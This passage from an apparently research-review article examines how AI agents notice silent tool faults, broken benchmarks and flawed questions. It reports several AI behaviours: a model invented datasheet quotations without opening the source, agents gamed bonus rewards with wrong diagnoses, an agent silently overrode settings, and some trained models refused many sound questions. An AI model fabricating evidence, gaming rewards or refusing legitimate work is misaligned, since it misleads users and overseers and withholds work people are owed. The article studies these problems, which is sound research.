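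When a result breaks a rule, the program leaves it in place and adds a note naming the broken rule and listing other tools that might supply the same information. The agent can ignore the note. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested this in August 2026 on ToolMaze, a set of tasks with faulty tools, using two DeepSeek V4 and two Qwen 3.7 models. The notes raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%.

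The list of other tools seems to have produced most of that gain. In a further test on two of the models, agents completed 29 of 114 tasks without notes, 30 with a general warning on every result, and 43 when that warning included the list. This fits Grok-4.20's behaviour on the altered command-line tasks, where it often recognised a problem without finding a way past it. However, a warning on every result gave agents little help in identifying the suspect ones, so the test doesn't show whether warning only on suspect results would help without the list.

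Most of these experiments used faults that the rules were well suited to catch. For a harder test, the researchers took eight kinds of fault from published accounts of silent failures in working systems. The person who wrote the faults had not seen the program's rules. Detection fell to about 46%. In the run with the smaller DeepSeek model, the program caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values, such as data moved into the wrong field, but only 6 of 27 errors inside plausible text. It missed all eight truncated outputs and seven of the ten in which an error page had replaced the real content.

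The notes made no difference to how many tasks agents completed in that experiment. But without them, a wrong value reached a later step or the final answer in about one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace one. Nearly two-thirds of the runs where this happened still passed the task's own test. A completion score, like Kraishan's recovery measure, can miss the harm a silent error does.

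Panthi and Abdelfattah also ran the program on 53,078 real responses recorded from 427 public tools. It learned its rules from some of the responses and flagged 0.80% of those it had not seen. Some flags were clearly justified. An airport tool had returned the message "invalid ident" in a response marked as successful, and a tool that should have listed market prices had returned nothing. But 62% of the flags were for an unexpected extra field, which is often harmless. The researchers didn't check every flag, so 0.80% is neither the rate of real faults nor the rate of false alarms.

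### Checking the agent's requests

A checker can also inspect what the agent sends to a tool. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) changed the descriptions that a model reads before it uses a tool. They renamed inputs, added outdated examples that mention the old names, and listed similar but irrelevant tools. The tools still did the same things. A program then compared each request with the tool's current schema.

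The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. On one set of tasks, the changes caused it to fail 22 requests it had previously got right, and the checker could detect a problem in 20 of them. On the other set, the checker could detect a problem in all 45 such requests. These were mostly requests with no tool name or with a required input missing, so the schema was enough to reveal the mistake. Among all failed requests after the changes, including those the model had also got wrong before, the checker could detect a problem in 63 of 85 on the first set and 73 of 84 on the second.

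The checker then returned an explanation of the error to the model, with a prompt for a corrected request. This raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on one set and from 58.0% to 80.5% on the other. Asking again without an explanation barely helped. A schema violation is useful to a model because it shows exactly what to fix, whereas a note that a value seems odd leaves the model to work out the correct value.

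On the one set where the researchers tested each change separately, adding an extra tool lowered accuracy the most, by 4.7 points, compared with 1.3 for outdated examples and 0.7 for renamed inputs. This may not hold for other models. GPT-4o-mini, which has since been superseded, lost only 2.5 points on the harder set with all the changes combined.

### Valid form, wrong meaning

This checker's success is consistent with the poor results on plausible text, because a validator checks the shape of a message and not its meaning. It can catch a request that lacks a required input, but it accepts "Blockchain" as an interest and 1.21 billion as a population whether or not they are correct. Learned rules also cover signs, ranges and simple formulas, so Panthi and Abdelfattah's program can catch a negative price that a basic schema would accept as a number. The program still can't use these rules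 to determine what a user likes to watch.

| What went wrong | Breaks the schema? | Breaks a learned rule? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request leaves out a required input | Yes | Not needed | The schema |
| A price is −40 | No, if any number is allowed | Yes | Earlier prices |
| A summary lists "blockchain" for a football fan | No | No, if other users have that interest | The user's viewing history |
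| A new repository is public | No | Only if the reply shows its visibility and earlier ones were all private | Looking at the repository |

A better schema can catch some errors of meaning as format errors. If it requires a year with each population figure and rejects any year before 2024, the census figure no longer passes. But someone has to anticipate the error to write that rule, and a rule about years won't catch other kinds of mistakes.

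Comparing a tool's description before and after an update can also miss a change in behavior. The GitHub program's description did change between versions, so a comparison could have raised an alarm. But *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* reports that version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a program that gives agents access to databases, lets a certain request alter the database even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 rejects it. Both versions have the same description, so comparing descriptions would not reveal the change.

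Sometimes the agent can remove the assumption by specifying the setting. Both versions of the GitHub program created a private repository when the request specified one. Without that setting, the result depended on a default that the developers could change.

### From injected faults to natural ones

An injected fault gives researchers a known cause and a correct answer to compare with, so these experiments can separate noticing a fault from recovering from it. They can't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, partly because faults are far more common in the experiments. On normal ToolMaze tasks, Panthi and Abdelfattah's program raised a false alarm in 14 of 114 runs. If one task in 100 had a real fault and the program caught eight out of ten, then in 1,000 tasks it would catch 8 faults and raise false alarms in about 120 sound runs. Only about one flagged run in 16 would have a real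 fault. False alarms can also do harm. In the test on normal tasks, agents with the notes failed five tasks that they had completed without them, and completed five that they had failed.

Researchers also tend to inject faults that they know how to recognise. Panthi and Abdelfattah's program caught 79.6% of ToolMaze's own silent faults, but about 46% of faults based on real incidents. The second figure is probably the better guide to performance in practice, although the researchers still chose where and how often those faults occurred.

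Natural changes also tend to last. For example, an agent that repeats its request to the older GitHub program will get another public repository. Most of these experiments make recovery easier. Kraishan's faults happened once, and in the shopping tasks, the original tool would usually give the right value if the agent asked again. AGNI's changes do last, but it includes only those that GPT-5.5 could overcome, so its results don't show how agents handle changes that have no solution and that they should report.

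Even two runs with the same fault and the same outcome may not be comparable. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that a later tool result may contradict the injected error in time for the agent to correct it, only after the damage is done, or not at all. An agent that passes on a wrong number after seeing the right one makes a worse mistake than one that had no way to know. A score that counts both as failures to notice overstates how often better attention would have helped.

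Some researchers start from software updates instead of typed faults. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), for example, studies code that models repaired after a dependency changed, and varies the check used to decide whether to release the repair. There is less evidence about tool outputs. Recorded responses from public tools show that silent faults occur without anyone injecting them, but no agent was using those tools in the experiment, so nobody knows how many of the faults an agent would have noticed.

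## How often real tasks and data break their format

Evidence on how often formats break in ordinary work comes from accidents and audits. Two of the best-documented cases involve spreadsheets and no AI.

### Missing rows in England's COVID-19 figures

Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) reports that the agency's daily figures left out 15,841 cases between 25 September and 2 October 2020. The results had arrived as a CSV file, a plain-text format with no row limit. According to ICAEW, an accountants' institute, the agency used Excel's older .xls format, which holds only 65,536 rows, and lost some data when it opened the file. The process relied on the assumption that Excel would keep every row. FlowingData (2020), a data blog, quotes a Guardian report that Excel cuts off the bottom rows, which held the new tests.

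The Strathspey Herald, a Scottish newspaper, gives a slightly different account, in which the spreadsheet reached its maximum size and an automated process could no longer add names. In both accounts, the spreadsheet was still valid and full of genuine cases, so nothing in it looked wrong. The published totals also looked normal. The figure for 2 October was 6,968, which left out 4,786 cases, or about 41% of the true total. Comparing the number of rows sent with the number received would have exposed the loss on the first day.

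The agency found the fault overnight on 2 October in the process that loads lab results into its dashboards. It added the missing cases to the totals for the next two days, with a note that those totals were artificially high. Without the note, the correction would have looked like a sudden surge in infections.

Patients had received their results on time, but no one had warned their contacts. *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) found that contact tracing took six days on average for the affected cases, compared with three for others. It also found some evidence of extra infections outside households, but no clear increase in hospital admissions or deaths.

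### Genes that turn into dates

Excel converts text that looks like a date, so when biologists enter a list of genes, SEPT2 becomes 2-Sep and MARCH1 becomes 1-Mar. This breaks their assumption that the names will stay as typed. Excel gives no notice, and no error appears because a date is a valid cell value, so the change is easy to miss in a list of thousands of genes.

Researchers reported in 2004 that Excel can convert gene names to dates. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) measured how common these errors are in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*. Their program looked for columns with at least five gene names in the first 20 rows, then searched those columns for dates. They opened every suspect file by hand to confirm the errors. Among papers from 18 journals that came with gene lists in Excel, 704 of 3,597 (19.6%) had errors. In 166 of the 987 affected files,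 no other column identified the genes, which matters because a date can be ambiguous. For example, 1-Mar may originally have been MARCH1 or MARC1.

Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers, or 30.9%. Their rates for 2014 and 2015, which the earlier study also covered, were already 30.1% and 32.9%, so the higher overall rate doesn't mean that the problem had grown. They searched open-access genomics papers from many more journals, and their program also recognised gene names that had become five-digit numbers. Excel stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900, so if someone enters SEPT2 in 2016 and later formats the column as numbers, it becomes 42615. Such numbers accounted for 15.7% of the affected files they classified. If the same share applies to papers, excluding these errors would lower the rate only to about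 26%, so the choice of journals probably mattered too.

The committee that names human genes has since renamed the worst-affected ones, so that SEPT1 is now SEPTIN1, but the old names persist. *Gene Updater*, a paper on a repair tool, reports date errors in 28 of 81 gene-name files that journals published in June 2022. The new names also don't prevent errors in every language. Abeysooriya and colleagues found the gene AGO2 converted to a date in August, probably on a computer set to a language such as Spanish or Italian, so a file that is safe on one computer can be corrupted on another.

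### Faulty questions in tests for AI

People who write tests for AI systems also break their own formats by accident. The table covers four well-known tests: MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects; Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions from many fields; FrontierMath, research-level mathematics problems; and SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair real software.

| Test | Problems the figures cover | Result |
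|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,700 of 14,042, with 100 chosen at random from each subject | An estimated 6.49% of the whole test is faulty |
| Humanity's Last Exam | All 2,500 | 668 kept, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 | 135 corrected, 12 removed |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because OpenAI's o3 often failed them | 82 flawed |

The MMLU figures are the easiest to generalise because the sample was random. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimate that 0.62% of the questions have no correct option, 1.54% have several and 1.42% have the wrong answer in the key. Most of the other faults are unclear questions. Some correct options may have been lost when the compilers cut lists from five options to four. Kim and Jung later removed correct options on purpose. The 1.54% estimate is uncertain because more than three-quarters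 of it comes from 11 sampled questions in one large subject, professional law.

Letting models find suspect answer keys is cheaper. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a December 2026 study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions. Of the 69 keys in dispute, 63 were wrong. The method is likely to miss a wrong key when the models make the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

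In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) revised 1,143 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but that count overstates the number of broken questions. It includes questions where they corrected only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. Their test results give a better estimate. On text questions where they had changed the problem or its answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, a gain of 38 points. Across all text questions, it rose by 10 points. If nearly all of the overall gain came from the changed questions, they made up about 10 ÷ 38, or 26%, of the text questions. The estimate is similar for most of the other models tested, all now superseded.

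One chemistry question in the exam was impossible for the same kind of reason as Yang and Wang's flawed mechanics problems. It gave the wrong molecular masses, so no combination of the protein and lipid could add up to the stated total. The revised answers may slightly favor the models because the reviewers used models' answers as part of their evidence.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, but a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) by Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test. The hardest problems had about the same error rate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrections and 7 removals among the original 50. Very hard tests probably contain more errors partly because few people can check the answers.

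SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests to grade a model's code repairs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one set of tests failed any program without a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and 5.1% had other faults.

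The total of 59.4% can't be applied to the whole test, because a good model keeps failing the problems that reject correct repairs. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%. That is still higher than the earlier estimate of 5–10% in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Three software developers had reviewed every problem before the test's release, and this careful checking still missed many of the faults.

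Finance tests have similar problems. The Agentic Analyst, a blog, reports wrong answers in 2.2% of one test and problems in 12% of the public questions in another. In one official answer, a fund's managers were paid more than the fund had earned.

### When the right response loses the mark

A model that flags a broken question on one of these tests is usually marked wrong. If an MMLU question has no correct option, the answer key still lists one of the four letters, so a model that guesses at random has a one-in-four chance of getting the point, while a model that flags the problem instead of choosing a letter can't get it.

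A model that flagged every MMLU question without a correct option would lose at most 0.62 percentage points. But if about a quarter of the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam were faulty, a perfect solver that flagged all of them could score as low as 75%.

Graders can mark correct answers wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a grading fault, found in January 2026, that had affected the scores of GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2, all of which had solved the problem. Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident, because confident correct answers are counted as errors. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the corrected questions.

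A model can pass a broken test if it remembers what the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that wasn't in the problem description. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software. A high score on such problems may therefore reflect what the model saw in training rather than how well it repairs software.

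### An extraction service that raised no flags

There is much less published evidence from AI systems in everyday use. One of the few detailed accounts comes from the chip maker Infineon, where an agent finds values in datasheets for electronic components. Ye and Lin (2026) report in *Fidelity Is Not Enough* that engineers had given this pilot service 126 jobs since early 2026. The service logged the agent's tool use in 17 of them. In 14 of those, the documents were large enough for the service's automatic checks to apply, and the checks raised no flags.

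One of the checks couldn't have caught the most important problem, an invented value. It searches the datasheet for the value the agent reported, but it raises a flag only if the search tool returns an error, not if the search runs normally and doesn't find the value. Even for a check that worked perfectly, 14 jobs without a flag would be compatible with a true fault rate of up to 19%.

Before putting models into the service, Ye and Lin found that Qwen3.5-27B had filled in a form without reading the source. It returned correct values for every item in their test but never opened a datasheet, and it made up the text it presented as quotations. The usual score compares only the value with the datasheet, so these runs counted as successes. The model may have memorized the values in training, which wouldn't help with a new component.

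The cause was constrained decoding. The developers had supplied a schema to ensure the final answer had the right format. With Anthropic's models, the schema applied only to the final answer, but the software running Qwen applied it from the first token. This blocked the token that begins a tool call, so the model couldn't open the datasheet and could only fill in the schema. Ye and Lin fixed the problem by having the model submit its answer through a tool instead.

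A change like the ones AGNI makes on purpose also occurred by accident. Partway through the study, an update to the server running Qwen3.6-27B stopped the model from making proper tool requests when the schema was large, but every reply still arrived with the standard success code.

### Breaks that nobody reports

Ye and Lin list six failures, two of them silent, that came from moving their agent between models and servers. These counts can't be used to estimate what share of such failures are silent, because a silent failure is counted only if somebody finds it.

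Published incidents have the same bias. Someone has to notice the break, trace its cause and decide to publicise it, which a company may have little reason to do. Breaks that did visible harm or eventually contradicted other information are therefore overrepresented. Public Health England's spreadsheet error grew to thousands of missing cases a day. An error that dropped 20 cases a day might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

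Systematic scans avoid part of this bias by checking every file in a sample, whether or not anyone has complained. The gene-name studies did this, as did Panthi and Abdelfattah's scan of recorded tool responses. But a scan finds only the kinds of error it was designed to detect. Ziemann and colleagues searched for dates but not five-digit numbers, so they missed a form of the error that later accounted for about one in six affected files.

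Neither kind of evidence shows how often AI systems notice natural breaks. Calculating that rate would require counting the breaks they missed, and even Qwen's unread datasheets were discovered only because a person read the log.

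## Training and prompting systems to notice a break

To get a model to handle breaks, researchers mostly train it on breaks they have created. Others leave the model unchanged and build a program around it that tracks what the model has learned about its environment.

### Training on altered environments

Singh and colleagues used AGNI, their program for altering something that successful runs relied on, to make both training and test tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program gave each attempt 1 point if it passed the task's tests and 0 if it didn't. Their main method, GRPO, had the model attempt each task 16 times and reinforced the attempts that beat the group's average.

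They divided 8,000 command-line tasks into two halves, A and B, and made an altered version of every task in A. This gave them three training sets of equal size:

- ordinary, with A and B in their original form
- unpaired, with B in its original form and A only in its altered form
- paired, with A in both forms and no B

In paired training, the model sees the same job in two environments that differ only in the change it has to handle. Unpaired training lacks this contrast but covers twice as many different jobs.

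The table shows success rates on 140 new pairs of tasks in September 2026. The last column is the altered rate divided by the original rate.

| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Ordinary, GRPO | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Ordinary, ECHO | 68.7% | 26.3% | 38% |
| Unpaired, GRPO | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| Paired, GRPO | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
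| Paired, with action labels added at test time | 61.3% | 32.6% | 53% |
| Paired, with action labels in training | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

Ordinary GRPO training made Qwen3-8B a better agent but no more adaptable. It still kept only a fifth of its success when the environment changed, and its adaptation gap grew from 29 to 46 points. Including altered tasks in training raised the share of success it kept to about half and barely reduced its performance on the original tasks. The difference between paired and unpaired training is small enough to be due to chance, although paired training did at least as well with half as many different jobs. The larger Qwen3-14B also scored higher on altered tasks after paired training (35.5%) than after ordinary training (24.6%).

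The ECHO row makes the case for training on altered tasks less clear. ECHO also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. It did almost as well on altered tasks as unpaired GRPO training, even though it saw none of them in training. Learning what to expect from a command may help a model spot an odd result, but ECHO also raised success on the original tasks the most, so the gain may just reflect greater skill. Training with ECHO on altered tasks would show whether the two gains add up.

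Weaker agents often recognise a change without diagnosing it or revising their approach. This finding led to the action labels, which required the model to mark each command as execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. Adding this requirement to the prompt of an already trained model raised the score on altered tasks by 3 points, and training with it from the start raised it by 8.

Singh and colleagues then tried adding small bonuses for good sequences of labels and commands. One scheme rewarded the model for trying a new fix after a failure if it had also followed the failure with a "diagnose" or "revise" label. The model came to use one of those labels soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%. But the share of its commands that failed also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2%, and its success on altered tasks fell to 25.1%. A second scheme rewarded recovering from failures and checking the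 result. It left success at 38.0%, and the agent formally declared the task done in only 0.3% of runs. A third scheme combined the bonus for new fixes with bonuses for checking and finishing that were given only if the task passed, and it reached 38.8%. None of the schemes checked whether a diagnosis was correct, so the model could earn bonuses even when its diagnosis was wrong.

This training teaches the model to recover from a break but not to report it. Every altered task had a solution, so the model was never trained on one where it should have stopped and flagged the problem. It also received a full score when it overrode a setting without saying so.

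### Rewarding "I don't know"

If a task has no solution, training has to reward something other than solving it. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) first trained four small models without such a reward, using about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all solvable. The models had a standing instruction to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but after training they almost never gave that reply. On one set of flawed word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%.

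The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with flawed versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote by deleting a condition, making one vague or contradictory, or removing the question. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 90% of new flawed problems, compared with 2% after ordinary training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 75%, up from 0%. But the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, refused only 1% and needed a mix with 30% flawed problems to learn to refuse. Accuracy on sound problems usually fell by less than 5 points, though it fell by 7 to 10 points for the three Qwen models on a set of 40 competition questions.

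The scoring rule explains why the mix matters. A correct answer to a sound problem earned 1 point, as did refusing a flawed one, and everything else earned 0. Suppose a model can't tell the two kinds apart. If a share *q* of the problems is flawed, refusing earns *q* points on average. Answering earns (1 − *q*)*p*, where *p* is the chance of getting the problem right if it is sound. Refusing therefore pays whenever

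*p* < *q* ÷ (1 − *q*).

If 1% of the problems are flawed, a model that can't tell them from sound ones should refuse only if *p*, its chance of solving a sound problem, is below about 1%. The threshold rises to 11% when 10% of the problems are flawed and 43% when 30% are. When half are flawed, such a model never does better by answering. With that mix, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on sound problems fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%. Both models kept most of their accuracy, so they must have learned to tell many of the flawed problems from the sound ones.

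*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) rewarded abstention without using flawed questions. A right answer scored 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence. The middle score matters because GRPO compares each attempt with the average for its group. If a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention and both score −1, neither beats the average and the model learns nothing from them. If the abstention scores 0, it beats the average and becomes more likely. In a group that also contains a right answer, the right answer gains the most.

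Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on factual questions with supporting documents, using a reward that scored abstentions between right and wrong answers. Its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Training with a two-way reward, which lacked the middle score, produced more right answers (60.3%) but also 39.5% wrong answers and almost no abstentions. The middle score therefore lowered right answers by about 4 percentage points and wrong answers by 20.

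A fixed reward can also lead a model to abstain on everything, as *KARL* (2026) describes. On a hard question, every attempt may be either wrong or an abstention, so abstaining scores above the average and becomes more common. Once every attempt is an abstention, they all score the same and learning stops, even if the model could have found the answer with practice. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a related problem for agents that search for information, since refusing takes much less work than a long search. Its remedy is to lower the reward for refusing when the model can often answer the question, or when it has been refusing too much.

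*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the three-way reward using the model's success rate on each question. Training pushes the model away from abstaining on a question if three of four attempted answers are right, and towards abstaining if only one is. The adjusted reward beat the fixed one on 17 of 31 sets of questions, which is little better than chance, and the researchers trained each version only once.

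Generous rewards for abstaining don't always lead a model to abstain on everything. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), an abstention earns as much as a right answer, so a model could earn the maximum reward by never answering. Qwen3-8B still abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on one question set.

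### Paying for the reason

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trains a model to say what is wrong with a flawed question by making most of the reward depend on the explanation. In one flawed problem, the model has to find *x*² + *y* without a definition of *y*. It gets 0.3 points for replying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it also says that *y* is undefined. A second model checks the explanation against a reference. The model loses 1 point for refusing a sound question.

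They applied this to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, after first training it on 4,600 worked examples. The table gives results from April 2026.

| Version | Refused unanswerable questions | Also named what was missing | Refused sound questions | Right on sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Untrained, with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
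| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| Full training | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Full training, no penalty for needless refusals | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |

The model in the third row is a fairer baseline than the untrained model, since it had similar training apart from the unanswerable questions. Compared with it, learning to refuse raised needless refusals from 0.5% to 20.4% and lowered accuracy by 10 points. Liang and colleagues call the increase in needless refusals modest because they measure it against the untrained model. Refusing one sound question in five is a serious drawback for most uses, although a larger model might refuse fewer.

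Prompting with five examples, only one of them unanswerable, closed most of the gap between the untrained model's refusal rate and the trained model's. This fits the earlier evidence that a sentence about missing options, or a "flawed" status, can sharply change what a model reports. A prompt may be enough to bring out the skill in a model that already has it.

### Inferring hidden rules during a task

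A prompt has to be written before anyone knows what will break. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents TTExplore, which instead has a model work out the rules as it goes. The researchers tested it in text-based worlds with unstated rules. In a simulated house, for example, an agent must stand in front of an object to use it and can carry only one thing at a time. If the agent breaks either rule, the only feedback is "Nothing happened". This shows that the action failed but not why, so agents often repeat it.

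The program divides the work between an actor and a thinker:

1. The actor takes six steps, with a short thought before each.
2. The thinker reads the whole history, including the actions that failed.
3. It writes a summary of progress, a guess at the hidden rule behind the failures, and a new plan.
4. The program adds this text to what the actor reads, and the actor continues from where it was.

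Across five worlds, the average progress score rose from 27.8 to 46.7 out of 100 with Llama-3-8B as the actor, and from 40.9 to 54.3 with Qwen2.5-7B. Runs took about 1.4 times as long.

In these results, Chen and colleagues left the actor unchanged but trained the thinker, a 7B model, by giving it a point whenever the actor made more progress after reading its advice. How much an untrained thinker helps depends on the models. When Qwen2.5-7B served as its own thinker, its score rose only to 45.4. An untrained Qwen2.5-72B raised that actor's score to 56.7, slightly higher than the trained thinker did, but it helped Llama much less than the trained thinker did.

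The hidden rules also stayed the same throughout each task. TTExplore shows that a model can recover from a wrong assumption it started with, which is easier than giving up one that has been working.

### Keeping rules that evidence can overturn

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) deals with rules that stop being true. The language model stays fixed, and a separate program keeps an initially empty list of rules about the environment. Each rule has the form "if this condition holds and the agent does this, that will happen", so its prediction can fail.

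1. Before an action, the system predicts the result.
2. If the actual result differs, or if the agent needs to know something before it can decide, the system proposes one or more rules that would explain it.
3. It tests them, either by waiting for ordinary events that bear on them or by running an experiment. It fixes in advance which results would count for and against each rule.
4. It accepts a rule only after support from enough separate episodes, objects and tests. The surprise that suggested the rule can't be its only support.
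5. Accepted rules can then change the agent's predictions and plans, but only in situations like those where the evidence was gathered.
6. When a rule fails, the system narrows it to the cases that still have support. If too little support remains, the agent stops using it until new evidence restores it. If repeated failures leave no support, the system retires it.

Models tested on AutumnBench often kept using a rule after recognising that observations contradicted it. EvoBelief makes it harder for a model to keep using such a rule, because the program determines when a rule has lost its support.

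The researchers tested this in a simple grid world where the agent must unlock a door and pick up a box. A blue key opens the door for the first 20 episodes, and then, without notice, only a green one does. A red key matches the door's colour but never works. Two versions add another unusual rule. The table shows success before and after the switch, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model. WorldEvolver is an earlier program that also learns from failed predictions.

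| Version | No learned rules | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 95% |
| Door needs a second, empty-handed push | 2% → 0% | 7% → 17% | 78% → 82% |
| Easier control | 48% → 50% | 20% → 27% | 83% → 78% |

EvoBelief did better after the switch in the first version, probably because it used its early episodes for experiments and what it had learned about the box still held. Without the experiments, success fell to the level of the model with no learned rules, because the important rules never gained enough independent support. This agrees with the theoretical point that a solver sometimes has to probe for a change instead of waiting for evidence.

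The switch in the grid world is unannounced, but its effect is easy to see because the door stays locked. In contrast, a plausible wrong value from a tool may not contradict any prediction. The grid world also has no random failures that might make a good rule look wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a less predictable environment would need statistical tests instead of simple counts. Page's running total is one such test.

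### General noticing or familiar breaks

A model trained on broken tasks might learn to check anything odd, or only to handle the kinds of break it saw in training. To find out which, researchers have to test it on a kind of break that was absent from its training. They also need to test it on similar tasks that aren't broken, to check for false alarms.

| Study | Training or development | Test | What was new |
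|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Altered command-line tasks | Other altered command-line tasks | Tasks only, in one case from another source |
| Liang and colleagues | Several sets of unanswerable questions | Two other sets | Sets of questions |
| Shi and colleagues | Flawed mathematics | Questions about unknowable facts | Kind of break, but with no answerable facts for comparison |
| Wei and colleagues | Factual questions | School mathematics | Subject, but with no flawed problems |
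| Pan and colleagues | Factual questions with known answers | Six kinds of unanswerable question | Probably most of the kinds |
| Chen and colleagues | Two text worlds | Three others | Whole worlds, with their own hidden rules |
| Wang and colleagues | A switched key | A switched key with new layouts and names | Layouts and names only |

The AGNI result is the strongest evidence that training helps with silent changes, but it reveals little about new kinds of change. The same program made the training and test alterations, and both fall into the same four categories: what the agent sees, which tools it has, what it is allowed to do and how the system responds. The benefit was much smaller even on tasks from a new source. On altered tasks from TB-Lite, a harder set, paired training raised success only from 2.7% to 5.0%. Similarly, training raised the rate at which Liang and colleagues' model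 refused unanswerable questions by 59 points on sets related to its training data, but by only 10 and 9 points on the two other sets. However, the model already refused 82% of the questions in one of those two sets before training.

In the most striking case of transfer, Shi and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after training on flawed mathematics, refused 99% of questions about unknowable facts, such as where all the aliens live. They conclude that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. It may instead have learned to refuse anything that didn't look like a solvable mathematics problem. The test included no answerable factual questions, so its results don't show which explanation is correct.

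That worry is realistic. Wei and colleagues also tested an older method, which trains a model to copy "I don't know" on factual questions it can't answer. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 83.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. Afterward, it refused 91.3% of them. When trained with the three-way reward instead, it refused only 2.7% and solved 84.6%. Its caution about facts therefore led to few needless refusals in mathematics, but all the problems were sound, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have noticed a flawed one.

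Pan and colleagues come closest to testing on kinds of break that were absent from training. They trained on 656 factual questions that all had answers, then tested on questions with false premises, missing context, outdated information and other faults. Their method did best on false premises among the training methods they compared, for one of the two models. That suggests some transfer, unless the training questions already included false premises. They also scored only whether the model abstained, not whether it identified the fault.

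TTExplore's thinker helped in worlds it had never seen, though less than in familiar ones. With Llama-3-8B as the actor, the average gain was 33 points in the two training worlds and 9 in the three new ones. Some of the 9-point gain may not come from training, because with Qwen2.5-7B as the actor, an untrained thinker did as well as the trained one in BabyAI, one of the new worlds.

Kamiński and colleagues found that their probes transferred poorly between different kinds of unanswerable question, which is another reason for doubt. A model may have no single internal signal that a question can't be answered for training to strengthen.

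Researchers could measure transfer by training a model on alterations from three of AGNI's four headings and testing it on the fourth, using the original tasks to check for false alarms. If the model improved on the fourth about as much as one trained on all four, it would have learned something more general than a list of fixes.

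## Testing whether a system notices

A program that rejects every task would score 30 out of 30 on the flawed mechanics problems that Yang and Wang wrote, the same as GPT-6 Astra. Only the scores on the sound versions of those problems would distinguish the program from GPT-6 Astra.

A system shouldn't be able to identify a flawed twin from the changed detail alone. If only flawed problems had a downward gauge reading, a system could reject every downward reading without doing any mechanics. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, which tests whether models know when to use a tool. They pair each of two tools with each of two situations. A humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, and a dehumidifier does the reverse, so neither the tool nor the room alone determines the answer. A tester could similarly pair each of two beams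 with each of two gauge readings, where each reading is possible for only one of the beams.

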